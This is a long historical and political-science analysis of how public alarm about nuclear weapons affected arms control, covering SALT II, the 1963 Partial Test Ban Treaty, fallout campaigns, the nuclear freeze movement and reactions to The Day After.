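To separate the influence of public opinion from coincidence, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a crisis and randomly varied what they were told about the public's views. The legislators were more willing to use military force when the public was in favour, and they believed that defying public opinion would be politically damaging. Israel's parliament has only 120 seats, so the sample had to be small and the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

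The crisis was hypothetical, and the choice was about using force rather than limiting arms. The public can have a clear view on whether to bomb a target, but few people have one on how many warheads a missile may carry. The result also carries a risk for campaigners, because legislators who follow public opinion would follow it towards war when people are angry, as well as towards talks when they are frightened.

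The public can also influence policy by choosing who holds office. Tomz and colleagues asked citizens in Israel and the United States to evaluate parties or candidates whose characteristics varied at random. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and much more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

The experiment showed voters each candidate's security policy alongside everything else, which may be why its result seems to conflict with the surveys in which hardly anyone names nuclear war as a main problem. In a real campaign, candidates may hold the same view of nuclear weapons or never mention them. Voters may therefore be willing to choose a candidate based on security policy but seldom get a clear choice about arms control.

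### Negotiating with the rival and with the home audience

Even a leader who wants an agreement needs approval for it at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game in which a leader bargains with a foreign government at one level and needs the approval of a legislature, a party, the armed forces or voters at the other. Putnam called the agreements that would win this approval a country's "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

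Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union are negotiating how many inspections each will allow every year. (The numbers here are invented.) The US Senate will reject any treaty with fewer than five, and the Soviet leadership will accept no more than eight, so any number from five to eight can succeed. If public fear of war makes senators keener on a treaty, they may accept as few as three, and more agreements become possible. If the public fears Soviet cheating instead, senators may insist on at least ten, and no agreement can satisfy both sides.

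A large win-set weakens a country's bargaining position. If Moscow knows that the Senate will accept only three inspections, it can hold out for three. A negotiator whose legislature is hard to please can refuse such a demand by pointing out that the treaty would fail at home. Public eagerness for peace therefore makes an agreement more likely but can worsen its terms. A hostile public can strengthen a negotiator, unless its opposition rules out every treaty the other side would accept.

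Two governments signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, but one could not ratify it. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) describes how President Carter took office in January 1977 hoping for quick progress and substantial reductions. The Soviet Union rejected his first proposal for deep cuts that March. In June 1979 he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a more modest treaty, which allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250.

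Carter then needed the votes of 67 of the 100 senators to approve the treaty. Polls in the late 1970s found that large majorities favoured an arms agreement with Moscow in general, but far fewer people supported this one. Its best-organised opponents were former officials and academics in the Committee on the Present Danger. They warned that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep its heaviest missiles, which they thought could destroy American missiles in their silos. They were as worried about nuclear war as many campaigners were, but they thought the danger came from Soviet strength.

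To win over doubtful senators, Carter approved a large new missile, the MX, and promised higher military spending. These concessions made the treaty less attractive to senators who wanted real disarmament, three of whom had already warned that they might vote against it because it cut arms so little. In September a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba held up the debate. In November Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and in December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put the treaty aside, and it never came to a vote.

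Nobody can know whether the Senate would have approved SALT II if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan. The treaty was already in trouble because of opposition from Americans, rather than because of the Soviet negotiators. Although it was never ratified, both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986.

Political scientists disagree about how this affects presidents who want arms control. A common view is that hawks find it easier to achieve because nobody can accuse them of being soft, just as Richard Nixon could visit communist China more easily than a more liberal president could have. *The Ratification Premium* accepts this reasoning but argues that dovish presidents can overcome their disadvantage by making deals with other elites. Jimmy Carter tried this with the MX missile but still did not win enough support.

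*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that some treaties have done better because they served several purposes at once, so people who disagreed about arms control could support them. Its main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defences against missiles. Some supporters wanted disarmament, some wanted to make surprise attack less tempting, and others hoped to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. If this is right, campaigners who want a treaty need the votes of people who do not share their fear, and they may have to accept what those people want in return.

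### Experts instead of publics

Another explanation credits arms agreements mostly to a small number of specialists. Emanuel Adler argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that the idea of nuclear arms control came largely from an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. Leaders had no experience of war between nuclear powers to learn from, so they relied on the experts' theories.

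One such theory was that defences against missiles could make war more likely. A country that felt protected might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The theory can sound odd because defending a city seems harmless. The American Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, but Kosygin rejected it. Five years later, their countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited these defences.

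Meanwhile, scientists had been discussing the theory across the Cold War divide, partly at the Pugwash conferences. Soviet scientists who attended could take the arguments home to colleagues and officials. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced such contacts in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, which Knopf calls the definitive account. The contacts sometimes led to practical cooperation. In 1986, American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake-measuring instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, with the help of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. This showed that the Soviet government would allow a kind of monitoring on its own soil that many Americans had assumed it would refuse.

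It is hard to prove that conversations among scientists changed a government's policy. The Soviet Union had a simpler reason to sign the ABM Treaty, since it feared losing an expensive race in missile defence to a richer country with better computers. Risse-Kappen responds to this kind of objection in *Ideas do not float freely*, a study of how the Cold War ended. Economic decline gave Mikhail Gorbachev a reason to change Soviet policy, but Risse-Kappen argues that power or interests alone cannot explain the specific changes, and that coalitions of people in different countries help to explain them.

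Experts and the public may also play different roles. Protest can force a government to negotiate, but Knopf found that protesters had little say in working out what to limit and how to check it. The ABM Treaty doesn't show which group mattered more, because experts supplied the argument for it but American protesters had also campaigned against missile defences in the late 1960s. An agreement that experts wanted and the public ignored would be a clearer test.

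The explanation based on experts offers less reassurance than people who distrust mass campaigns may expect, because experts also designed the missiles and filled the Committee on the Present Danger. Experts who share a theory of what is dangerous can help rivals agree when leaders are willing to listen. Stalin was unwilling, so the expertise behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report had little effect.

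### When one rival is an autocracy

The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favours a strong American nuclear deterrent, argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. If so, a frightened public could push a democratic government into concessions while a rival dictatorship made none.

The Soviet Union provides some support for this. It had a large official peace movement, which criticised American weapons. When a few Muscovites founded an independent group in 1982 to build trust between the two countries, the authorities harassed its members and sent one of its founders, the artist Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital.

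The objection is strongest against campaigns for unilateral disarmament. Fiske's review found that Americans clearly supported a freeze by both sides but not one by the United States alone. A demand for mutual limits doesn't require a government to disarm first, although the rival may still delay, hoping that protesters will pressure that government into a better offer.

Autocratic governments take some account of public opinion. In a field experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. About a third responded to an ordinary request, and counties were more likely to respond when the writer mentioned possible collective action. Local officials evidently worry about unrest. But the requests concerned welfare payments, which a county can provide without affecting national security.

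Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran survey experiments in China on territorial disputes and found that people disapproved more of inaction if their government had first explicitly threatened to use force. So Chinese leaders, too, may lose public support if they back down. However, respondents approved of vague threats even when nothing followed, and they accepted restraint more readily when the government presented it as a way to succeed later. A government that controls the news can use such explanations to make a compromise acceptable, or it can stir up anger that makes compromise harder.

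An autocrat, once convinced, may also have fewer people to persuade at home. Soviet leaders had no independent senate to satisfy, so a scientist or adviser with access to them could have a large effect quickly. Gorbachev made overtures to the West partly because of economic problems and partly because he was deeply concerned about nuclear war. Rendall describes him as the major exception to leaders' general neglect of the problem. Gorbachev's case suggests that outsiders have a better chance of influencing an autocracy through the people its ruler trusts than through its public. It also shows that much depends on who the ruler is. Because power is so concentrated, a successor can abandon an agreement without anyone else's approval.

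Even if autocracies did follow public opinion, they might not show restraint. In 2018, 75% of Russians said that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would end in human extinction, but Russians have seen the United States as the main source of that danger since at least the late 1990s. Rendall reports that both Russians and Americans would like all nuclear powers to disarm but doubt that this is feasible, largely because they believe other countries stand in the way. Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favour keeping their country's nuclear weapons.

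## Fallout, public alarm and the test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It followed nine years of public alarm about radioactive fallout, the contaminated dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on land and crops. Opinion polls and declassified papers support a weaker claim than the one campaigners often make, which is that the treaty proves a frightened public can bring rivals together.

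### From a fishing boat to baby teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and almost twice as powerful as its designers had expected, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of American government documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). In May, a military study found that such an explosion could contaminate about 5,000 square miles badly enough to endanger life. Fallout from the test reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died in September.

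Inspectors in Japan then found radioactive tuna in the markets. People in the Suginami district of Tokyo, many of them housewives, started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by the summer of 1955 the national campaign had collected more than 30 million signatures. In Britain, activists founded the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in 1958 and marched between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. They wanted Britain to give up its own bombs, a demand that went well beyond a test ban.

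The largest American group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which began in 1957. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes its newspaper advertisement showing the famous pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning over a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists worldwide.

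Much of the worry concerned strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that the body treats like calcium. It settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents for their children's milk teeth. A tooth takes up strontium mostly while it is forming, so each one recorded the child's exposure around birth. The project eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. Its first results, published in November 1961, showed rising levels in children born in the early 1950s, and later results showed a far steeper rise in children born up to 1963.

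The teeth proved that fallout was getting into children, but not how many children it would harm. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing damaged health, although its internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government estimate from 2001 that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

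The Russell-Einstein Manifesto said that people did not connect the common danger with their own children. Parents who posted a child's tooth to St Louis had made that connection. They were also worrying about something that was already happening, whereas a nuclear war might never come.

### What Americans wanted

Even so, most Americans did not want their country to stop testing on its own. In *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis on public opinion and arms control, Graham (1989) examined 42 national and 18 state polls on testing. Graham argues that the public saw whether to keep testing as a separate issue from whether to sign a ban that also bound the Soviet Union. The table combines some of these results with figures from Boyer, the Harris (1963) survey *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, and the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public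 Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, which reprints Gallup's questions.

| Date | Question | Answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1954 | Go ahead with American hydrogen bomb tests? | 71% yes | Graham |
| April 1957 | Stop if all other nations stop? | 64% yes, 28% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
| April 1958 | Should the United States stop? | 28% yes, 60% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
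| Late 1959 | Continue the moratorium? | 77% yes | Boyer |
| March 1960 | Start testing again this year? (Minnesota) | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea | Graham |
| September 1961 | Approve of testing again after the Soviet Union did? (Minnesota) | 89% yes | Graham |
| July 1963 | Favour a test-ban agreement with the Russians? | 73% yes, 17% no | Harris |
| August 1963 | Should the Senate approve the treaty? | 61% yes, 18% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |

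Support for stopping nuclear tests appeared to fall from 64% in April 1957 to 28% in April 1958, even though Moscow had just announced a halt to its own tests. The wording of the questions probably explains the drop, since only the 1957 question specified that all other countries would stop too. A 1955 survey shows the difference more clearly. In it, 80% said the United States should not stop its hydrogen bomb tests, but most of them then said that an agreement binding all countries would be a good idea. Graham adds them to the 15% who wanted to stop anyway and calculates that about 65% supported a mutual ban.

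Soviet conduct affected opinion about American tests. The only poll in which a majority opposed them was taken in Minnesota in March 1960, when neither side was testing. Approval was almost universal once the Soviet Union had resumed testing. But most people already favoured resuming American tests by early summer 1961, before the Soviet tests, as the treaty talks dragged on.

Researchers disagree about whether support for a mutual ban was equally changeable. Boyer reports that opposition to testing weakened when relations with Moscow were tense and strengthened when they improved. Graham considers support for a mutual ban stable, at 67% on average. But the poll results had a standard deviation of 13 points, partly because pollsters kept changing the question. Support may have risen and fallen, but no single question was asked for long enough to measure the change.

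Public support was also partly conditional. In July 1963 only 47% of Americans favoured an agreement without reservations, while another 26% made their support conditional on inspections, Soviet good faith or American terms. Only 10% gave reducing fallout as their reason for wanting a ban, according to Harris, and 82% still approved of the American decision to test again in 1961. In other polls, about 10–20% cited fallout as a reason to oppose testing or support a ban. In 1961 most people did not think there was yet enough fallout in the air to be dangerous.

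The Democratic presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson ran into this problem in 1956, when he proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. President Eisenhower presented the proposal as one-sided and stressed the need for inspections. Graham argues that by emphasising fallout and American restraint, Stevenson and the campaigners who supported him lost people who would have accepted a ban on testing by both countries. Eisenhower was popular and would probably have won anyway, so the election is weak evidence about what a better campaign could have achieved.

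### The moratorium and the dispute over inspections

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be checked. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if Moscow did, and talks on a permanent ban began on 31 October, after all three nuclear powers had rushed to complete more tests.

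Underground tests were harder to police because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as spying. In January 1959 American scientists announced that new data made earthquakes and explosions harder to tell apart than the Geneva conference had thought. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Burr and Montford report that the work was so secret that years passed before anyone found the mistake. Until then, the overestimate strengthened the case for more inspections than Moscow would accept.

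The negotiators had nevertheless narrowed their differences by spring 1960. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and hopes of an agreement at that month's Paris summit collapsed. Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. Kennedy ordered underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

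The moratorium had lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspections. It shows that rivals can hold back while each has something to gain, but also that they can easily abandon a promise once relations deteriorate. Public fear of fallout did not stop either government from resuming tests.

### The missile crisis and the treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and surrounded the island with warships. During the thirteen-day crisis, the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds of war between one in three and even. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for American promises not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw similar missiles from Turkey.

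Both leaders turned to the test ban soon afterwards. On 28 October Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The United States had once wanted 20 and was now asking for 8 to 10, though Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev would not go higher, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

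The crisis did lead to the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, urgent messages had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had broadcast his final acceptance on the radio to save time. American officials had suggested a direct link before the crisis, but Moscow agreed only afterwards. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. The hotline is better evidence than the test ban that leaders acted on their own fear, because there was no mass campaign for it and it did nothing to stop other countries getting the bomb.

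Ten days before the hotline agreement, Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and reminded them that people on both sides "all breathe the same air" and "all cherish our children's future". He also announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev praised the speech highly, but American voters showed less interest. Arthur Schlesinger, another Kennedy aide, recorded that in the following week the White House received fewer than 900 letters about the speech and more than 28,000 about a bill on freight rates.

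The American and British negotiators then dropped underground tests from the proposed ban, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes. The new version needed no inspections because countries can detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside a rival's territory. The governments agreed on the text on 25 July, after twelve days of talks in Moscow.

### Winning over the Senate

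Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate. In March 1963 most Americans doubted that the two countries could agree on a ban. In May a private survey of senators found that a treaty covering all tests, including underground ones, would fall ten votes short. The public's doubt that a ban would happen and the shortage of Senate votes were therefore greater weaknesses in early 1963 than the public's stated views on a mutual ban.

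From October 1962, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped found SANE and carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, organised about thirty groups to lobby for a test ban. According to Graham, it was only in late spring 1963 that their public campaign explicitly emphasised that the ban would bind both sides. Cousins and other campaigners met Kennedy at the White House on 7 August, and he warned them that letters to Congress were running about fifteen to one against the treaty. The campaigners bought advertisements and recruited business leaders, scientists and clergy to speak for it.

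Officials planned their own campaign. According to the State Department's *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30*, they agreed that senators had to hear the military's views. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested polling Nobel Prize winners, expecting most to favour the treaty. The White House also sent senators to the signing in Moscow but kept Stevenson away, presumably to avoid reminding Republicans of the 1956 election campaign.

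The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would support the treaty only if the United States kept up an active programme of underground tests, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its monitoring of Soviet explosions. Kennedy agreed. Some supporters also thought the treaty would protect an American lead. In the Senate debate, preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), one speaker said that all but one of the committee's witnesses believed the United States had superior nuclear weapons.

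The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. Graham argues that new polls persuaded doubtful senators that they had nothing to gain from fighting it. Twenty-three senators regularly opposed Kennedy on related issues, so another dozen could have defeated the treaty. But a majority had supported a mutual ban for years, and the military's conditions removed the strongest argument against the treaty. The campaign probably mattered most by showing this existing support to senators whose mail suggested the opposite.

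### Why the governments agreed

Public alarm influenced American officials well before 1963, although in the records they talk more about their country's reputation than about fallout. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his advisers that a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot because everyone seemed to think the Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Four years later, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned against "the moral isolation of the United States" and mentioned the risk of losing allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain. Protesters abroad may therefore have influenced Washington more than American protesters did.

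Alarm did not lead directly to a treaty, however. In June 1954, three months after Bravo, Eisenhower rejected a ban. He moved towards one in 1957 and 1958, when he had scientific advisers who favoured a ban and evidence that the United States could test underground. He also told an opponent of the moratorium that continued testing offered nothing but an endless arms race. This suggests he was worried about more than his country's image.

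Fear after the missile crisis explains the timing better. It gave both leaders a reason to try again, but the United States had already proposed a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the draft American negotiators presented two months before the crisis was close to the final treaty. The change came from Khrushchev, who had rejected such a version until late spring 1963, so if fear persuaded him, it took more than six months to do so.

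Both governments also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard". He worried most about China, while the Soviet government worried about West Germany. In 1958 American analysts had suggested that Moscow saw a test ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Khrushchev also had a bitter quarrel with China, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as an opponent of a popular treaty.

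The wish to limit the spread of nuclear weapons is prominent in the documents, but it does not explain the final treaty well. A country could still develop a bomb through underground tests, and some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the treaty would stop anyone. In Moscow, Harriman probed Soviet interest in joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not respond. This motive also differs from the one campaigners describe. Two rivals who agree to keep a third country from getting nuclear weapons are protecting their own position, even if they believe that more nuclear powers would make war more likely.

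The difficulty of inspection explains why the ban was partial, but not why either government wanted one. It also makes it hard to tell from the treaty's terms how much the fallout campaign mattered. Atmospheric tests caused most of the fallout, and other countries could detect them without inspectors, so a government concerned only with fallout could have written much the same treaty as one concerned only with verification.

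Most plausibly, the campaigns made unrestricted testing embarrassing and kept a ban under discussion, while the missile crisis and the fear of new nuclear powers gave the leaders reasons to settle in 1963. By leaving out underground tests, they could agree without having to solve the inspection problem. The evidence is weakest on the Soviet side, since the documents Burr and Montford collected come from American files and mostly record what Americans thought Khrushchev wanted.

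Graham argues that campaigners could have helped to win a broader ban if they had talked less about fallout and more about binding both sides. Some of Kennedy's advisers believed he regretted settling for a limited ban once he saw how popular arms control was. But a complete ban was short of votes in the Senate. Better campaigning might have won those votes, but American voters couldn't change Khrushchev's mind about inspectors.

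### Less fallout and more underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford. They carried out none after signing the treaty, and strontium-90 levels in milk and children's teeth fell. France and China refused to sign and together exploded more than 70 weapons in the atmosphere after 1963, ending with a Chinese test in 1980. Underground tests also continued to leak radiation, with the worst leaks at a Soviet site in Kazakhstan, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

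The treaty did far less to slow the development of weapons. These commonly used counts include tests in all environments and exclude 1963.

| Country | Tests in 1958–62 | Tests in 1964–68 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 183 | 229 |
| Soviet Union | 172 | 75 |

American testing increased after the treaty, as the Joint Chiefs had demanded, while Soviet testing fell by more than half. Accounts that use only American figures leave out the Soviet decline. The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because the earlier period includes the bursts of testing before and after the moratorium. The decline in Soviet tests also did not lead to fewer Soviet missiles. Both countries continued to build new weapons, and the United States developed missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing"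 but "an arms-control disaster".

Public pressure fell sharply soon after ratification. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965, only 16% did. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazines also published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons.

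Boyer thinks the end of atmospheric testing helped cause this decline, because it stopped the regular news of explosions and contaminated milk that had made the weapons feel real. He also points to better relations with Moscow, hopes for nuclear power, and nuclear strategy too technical for most people to follow. The Vietnam War then drew much of the public's and peace activists' attention. Since all this happened within a few years, nobody can measure how much of the decline was due to the treaty.

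Polls suggest that ending fallout could not have removed most of the support for wider limits, because few people had supported a ban mainly for health reasons. In October 1966, 75% of Americans still thought the treaty had been a good idea, according to the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. But campaigns depend on a committed minority. For many of those people, especially parents, the treaty had dealt with the immediate danger, and a ban on underground tests offered their children little obvious protection.

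Protests against French testing in the South Pacific provide a rough comparison. France continued to test in the atmosphere there, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. The next year the French government announced that it would move its tests underground, and the dispute eased. Moving tests underground makes public anger harder to sustain, but not impossible. When France resumed underground testing in 1995 after a three-year pause, people rioted in Tahiti and shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine.

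## The nuclear freeze movement, The Day After and the INF Treaty

Public alarm about nuclear weapons faded after 1963 and returned around 1980. Over the next few years, millions of people marched in Western Europe and the United States, and about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first agreement to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons. People who believe that public awareness can slow an arms race cite these events more often than any others.

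### Missiles in Europe and a freeze at home

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile, three-warhead missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. Western European governments feared that the United States would not risk its own cities to answer an attack on theirs. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to place 572 American missiles in five European countries starting in 1983, and to offer the Soviet government talks on limiting such weapons in the meantime. The planned deployment consisted of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could hit the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes of launch, and 464 slower cruise missiles.

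Many Europeans thought the missiles made the superpowers more likely to fight a nuclear war in Europe. In the autumn of 1981, crowds of about 250,000 or more gathered in Bonn, London and Amsterdam, and women set up a protest camp outside the air base at Greenham Common in England. The largest demonstrations came in October 1983, weeks before the missiles were due, when two to three million people protested across Western Europe.

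The American campaign took up a short appeal that Randall Forsberg wrote in 1980, which called on both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal would have bound both sides, so it avoided the weakness that Graham found in the 1950s campaigns against testing. That November, voters in part of western Massachusetts approved the idea, and it passed in most of the towns there that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day.

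Reagan's officials helped the movement by talking as if people could survive a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recommended digging a hole and covering it with doors and dirt, and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it." Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, a history of how people received *The Day After*, describes such remarks as an attempt to calm the public. On 12 June 1982 protesters filled Central Park in New York. Overpeck puts the crowd at hundreds of thousands, while Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, puts it at more than a million. Later that year voters in ten states voted on freeze proposals, and only Arizona rejected one.

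By 1982, according to Overpeck, as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Politicians could therefore support the idea without much risk and do little about it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, and later that month it approved money for the MX missile. The Senate rejected a freeze in October.

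The European protesters did not stop the missiles either. Polls in several countries found majorities against deployment, but in 1983 West German and British voters re-elected governments that supported it. The British Labour Party, which had promised to give up nuclear weapons altogether, lost heavily. Many voters evidently disliked the missiles but cared more about other issues or disliked the alternative government more. The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common on 14 November. On 22 November the West German parliament voted to accept the Pershings, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva.

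### The dangers of autumn 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan called it "a crime against humanity" but kept his negotiators in Geneva. The share of Americans who told pollsters they worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June to 59% in late September, according to Powell. The polls can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the coming missile deployments, and some of those who worried more may also have become more hostile to Moscow.

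In early November NATO staff held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Overpeck repeats the common account that the Soviet military nearly mistook it for preparations for a real attack. The evidence is mixed. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and an American intelligence review, written in 1990 and declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without knowing it. But historians who later searched the archives of the Soviet Union and its allies found little sign that leaders in Moscow expected an attack. The public knew nothing of the alert at the time, so it could have frightened people who saw secret reports but could not have influenced public opinion.

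The public learned of a new way nuclear war might kill them. Powell traces the idea of nuclear winter to 1971, when the space probe Mariner 9 found Mars covered by a dust storm, with the air warmer than usual and the ground much colder. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who worked on the mission, wondered whether the same could happen on Earth. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities, forests and oil fields could cut midday sunlight by at least half. Sagan and four colleagues then modelled smoke and dust together. They predicted that a 5,000-megaton war would reduce sunlight to a few percent of normal and temperatures to −25°C, killing crops and farm animals.

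Sagan hired a public relations firm and announced the results on 30 October 1983 in Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine, nearly two months before they appeared in a scientific journal. At a conference the next day, American scientists discussed the results with Soviet colleagues by satellite.

Nuclear winter made the danger more fully shared than before. If the theory was right, a country that launched a large surprise attack would freeze and starve its own people even if the victim never fired back. In the payoff example above, the probability of catastrophe would be high for an attacker acting alone. Sagan drew this conclusion and called for deep cuts in both arsenals. In a March 1985 report to Congress, the Defense Department accepted that the effect was possible but treated it as one more reason for deterrence and missile defence.

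The predictions were also less certain than Sagan's campaign implied. In 1986 other researchers calculated milder cooling, which some called a "nuclear autumn". More recent climate models again predict severe cooling and famine after a large nuclear war.

### One hundred million viewers

*The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, follows people around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. A network executive got the idea from a film about an accident at a nuclear power station, not in response to Reagan. The film never makes clear who started the war. The makers turned down help from the Defense Department, which had insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union, but they also cut a reference to the Pershing missiles. The director, Nicholas Meyer, was less neutral in interviews, saying ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar."

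Freeze groups and the White House both expected The Day After to have a large effect. Freeze groups obtained copies before the broadcast, arranged group viewings and trained volunteers to speak to local reporters. According to Powell, a White House memo of 9 November set out a plan to supply officials and friendly columnists with arguments and to offer defence officials to local talk shows. The White House wanted viewers to conclude that Reagan's policies were the way to prevent a nuclear war like the one in the film.

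*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) examined what viewers concluded from the film. Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. They also examined calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. Views on weapons and nuclear war had hardly changed, and no new movement appeared. The one surprising change was that Reagan gained support, as presidents often do when Americans feel threatened from abroad.

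Overpeck cites two other polls that had similar results. One, from George Washington University, found no change in support for a freeze. The other, which Time magazine reported, found that after the film more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies and thought war less likely. The first poll may not be independent evidence, since William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, worked at the university.

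Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a more favourable verdict by asking different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more prominent in people's minds, and more people intended to act against it, especially among those who had watched. But people also felt less able to make a difference, thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and were less eager to survive one. Research on fear appeals associates this combination of high threat and low efficacy with avoidance, although here intentions to act still rose.

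The two studies can both be right, because a film can make people think about nuclear war without changing what they want the government to do about it. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared among people who had not watched, which the researchers attributed to the publicity around the film. The news could also explain them, since the missiles arrived in Europe and the Soviet negotiators walked out in the same weeks. None of this evidence shows how many people carried out their intentions.

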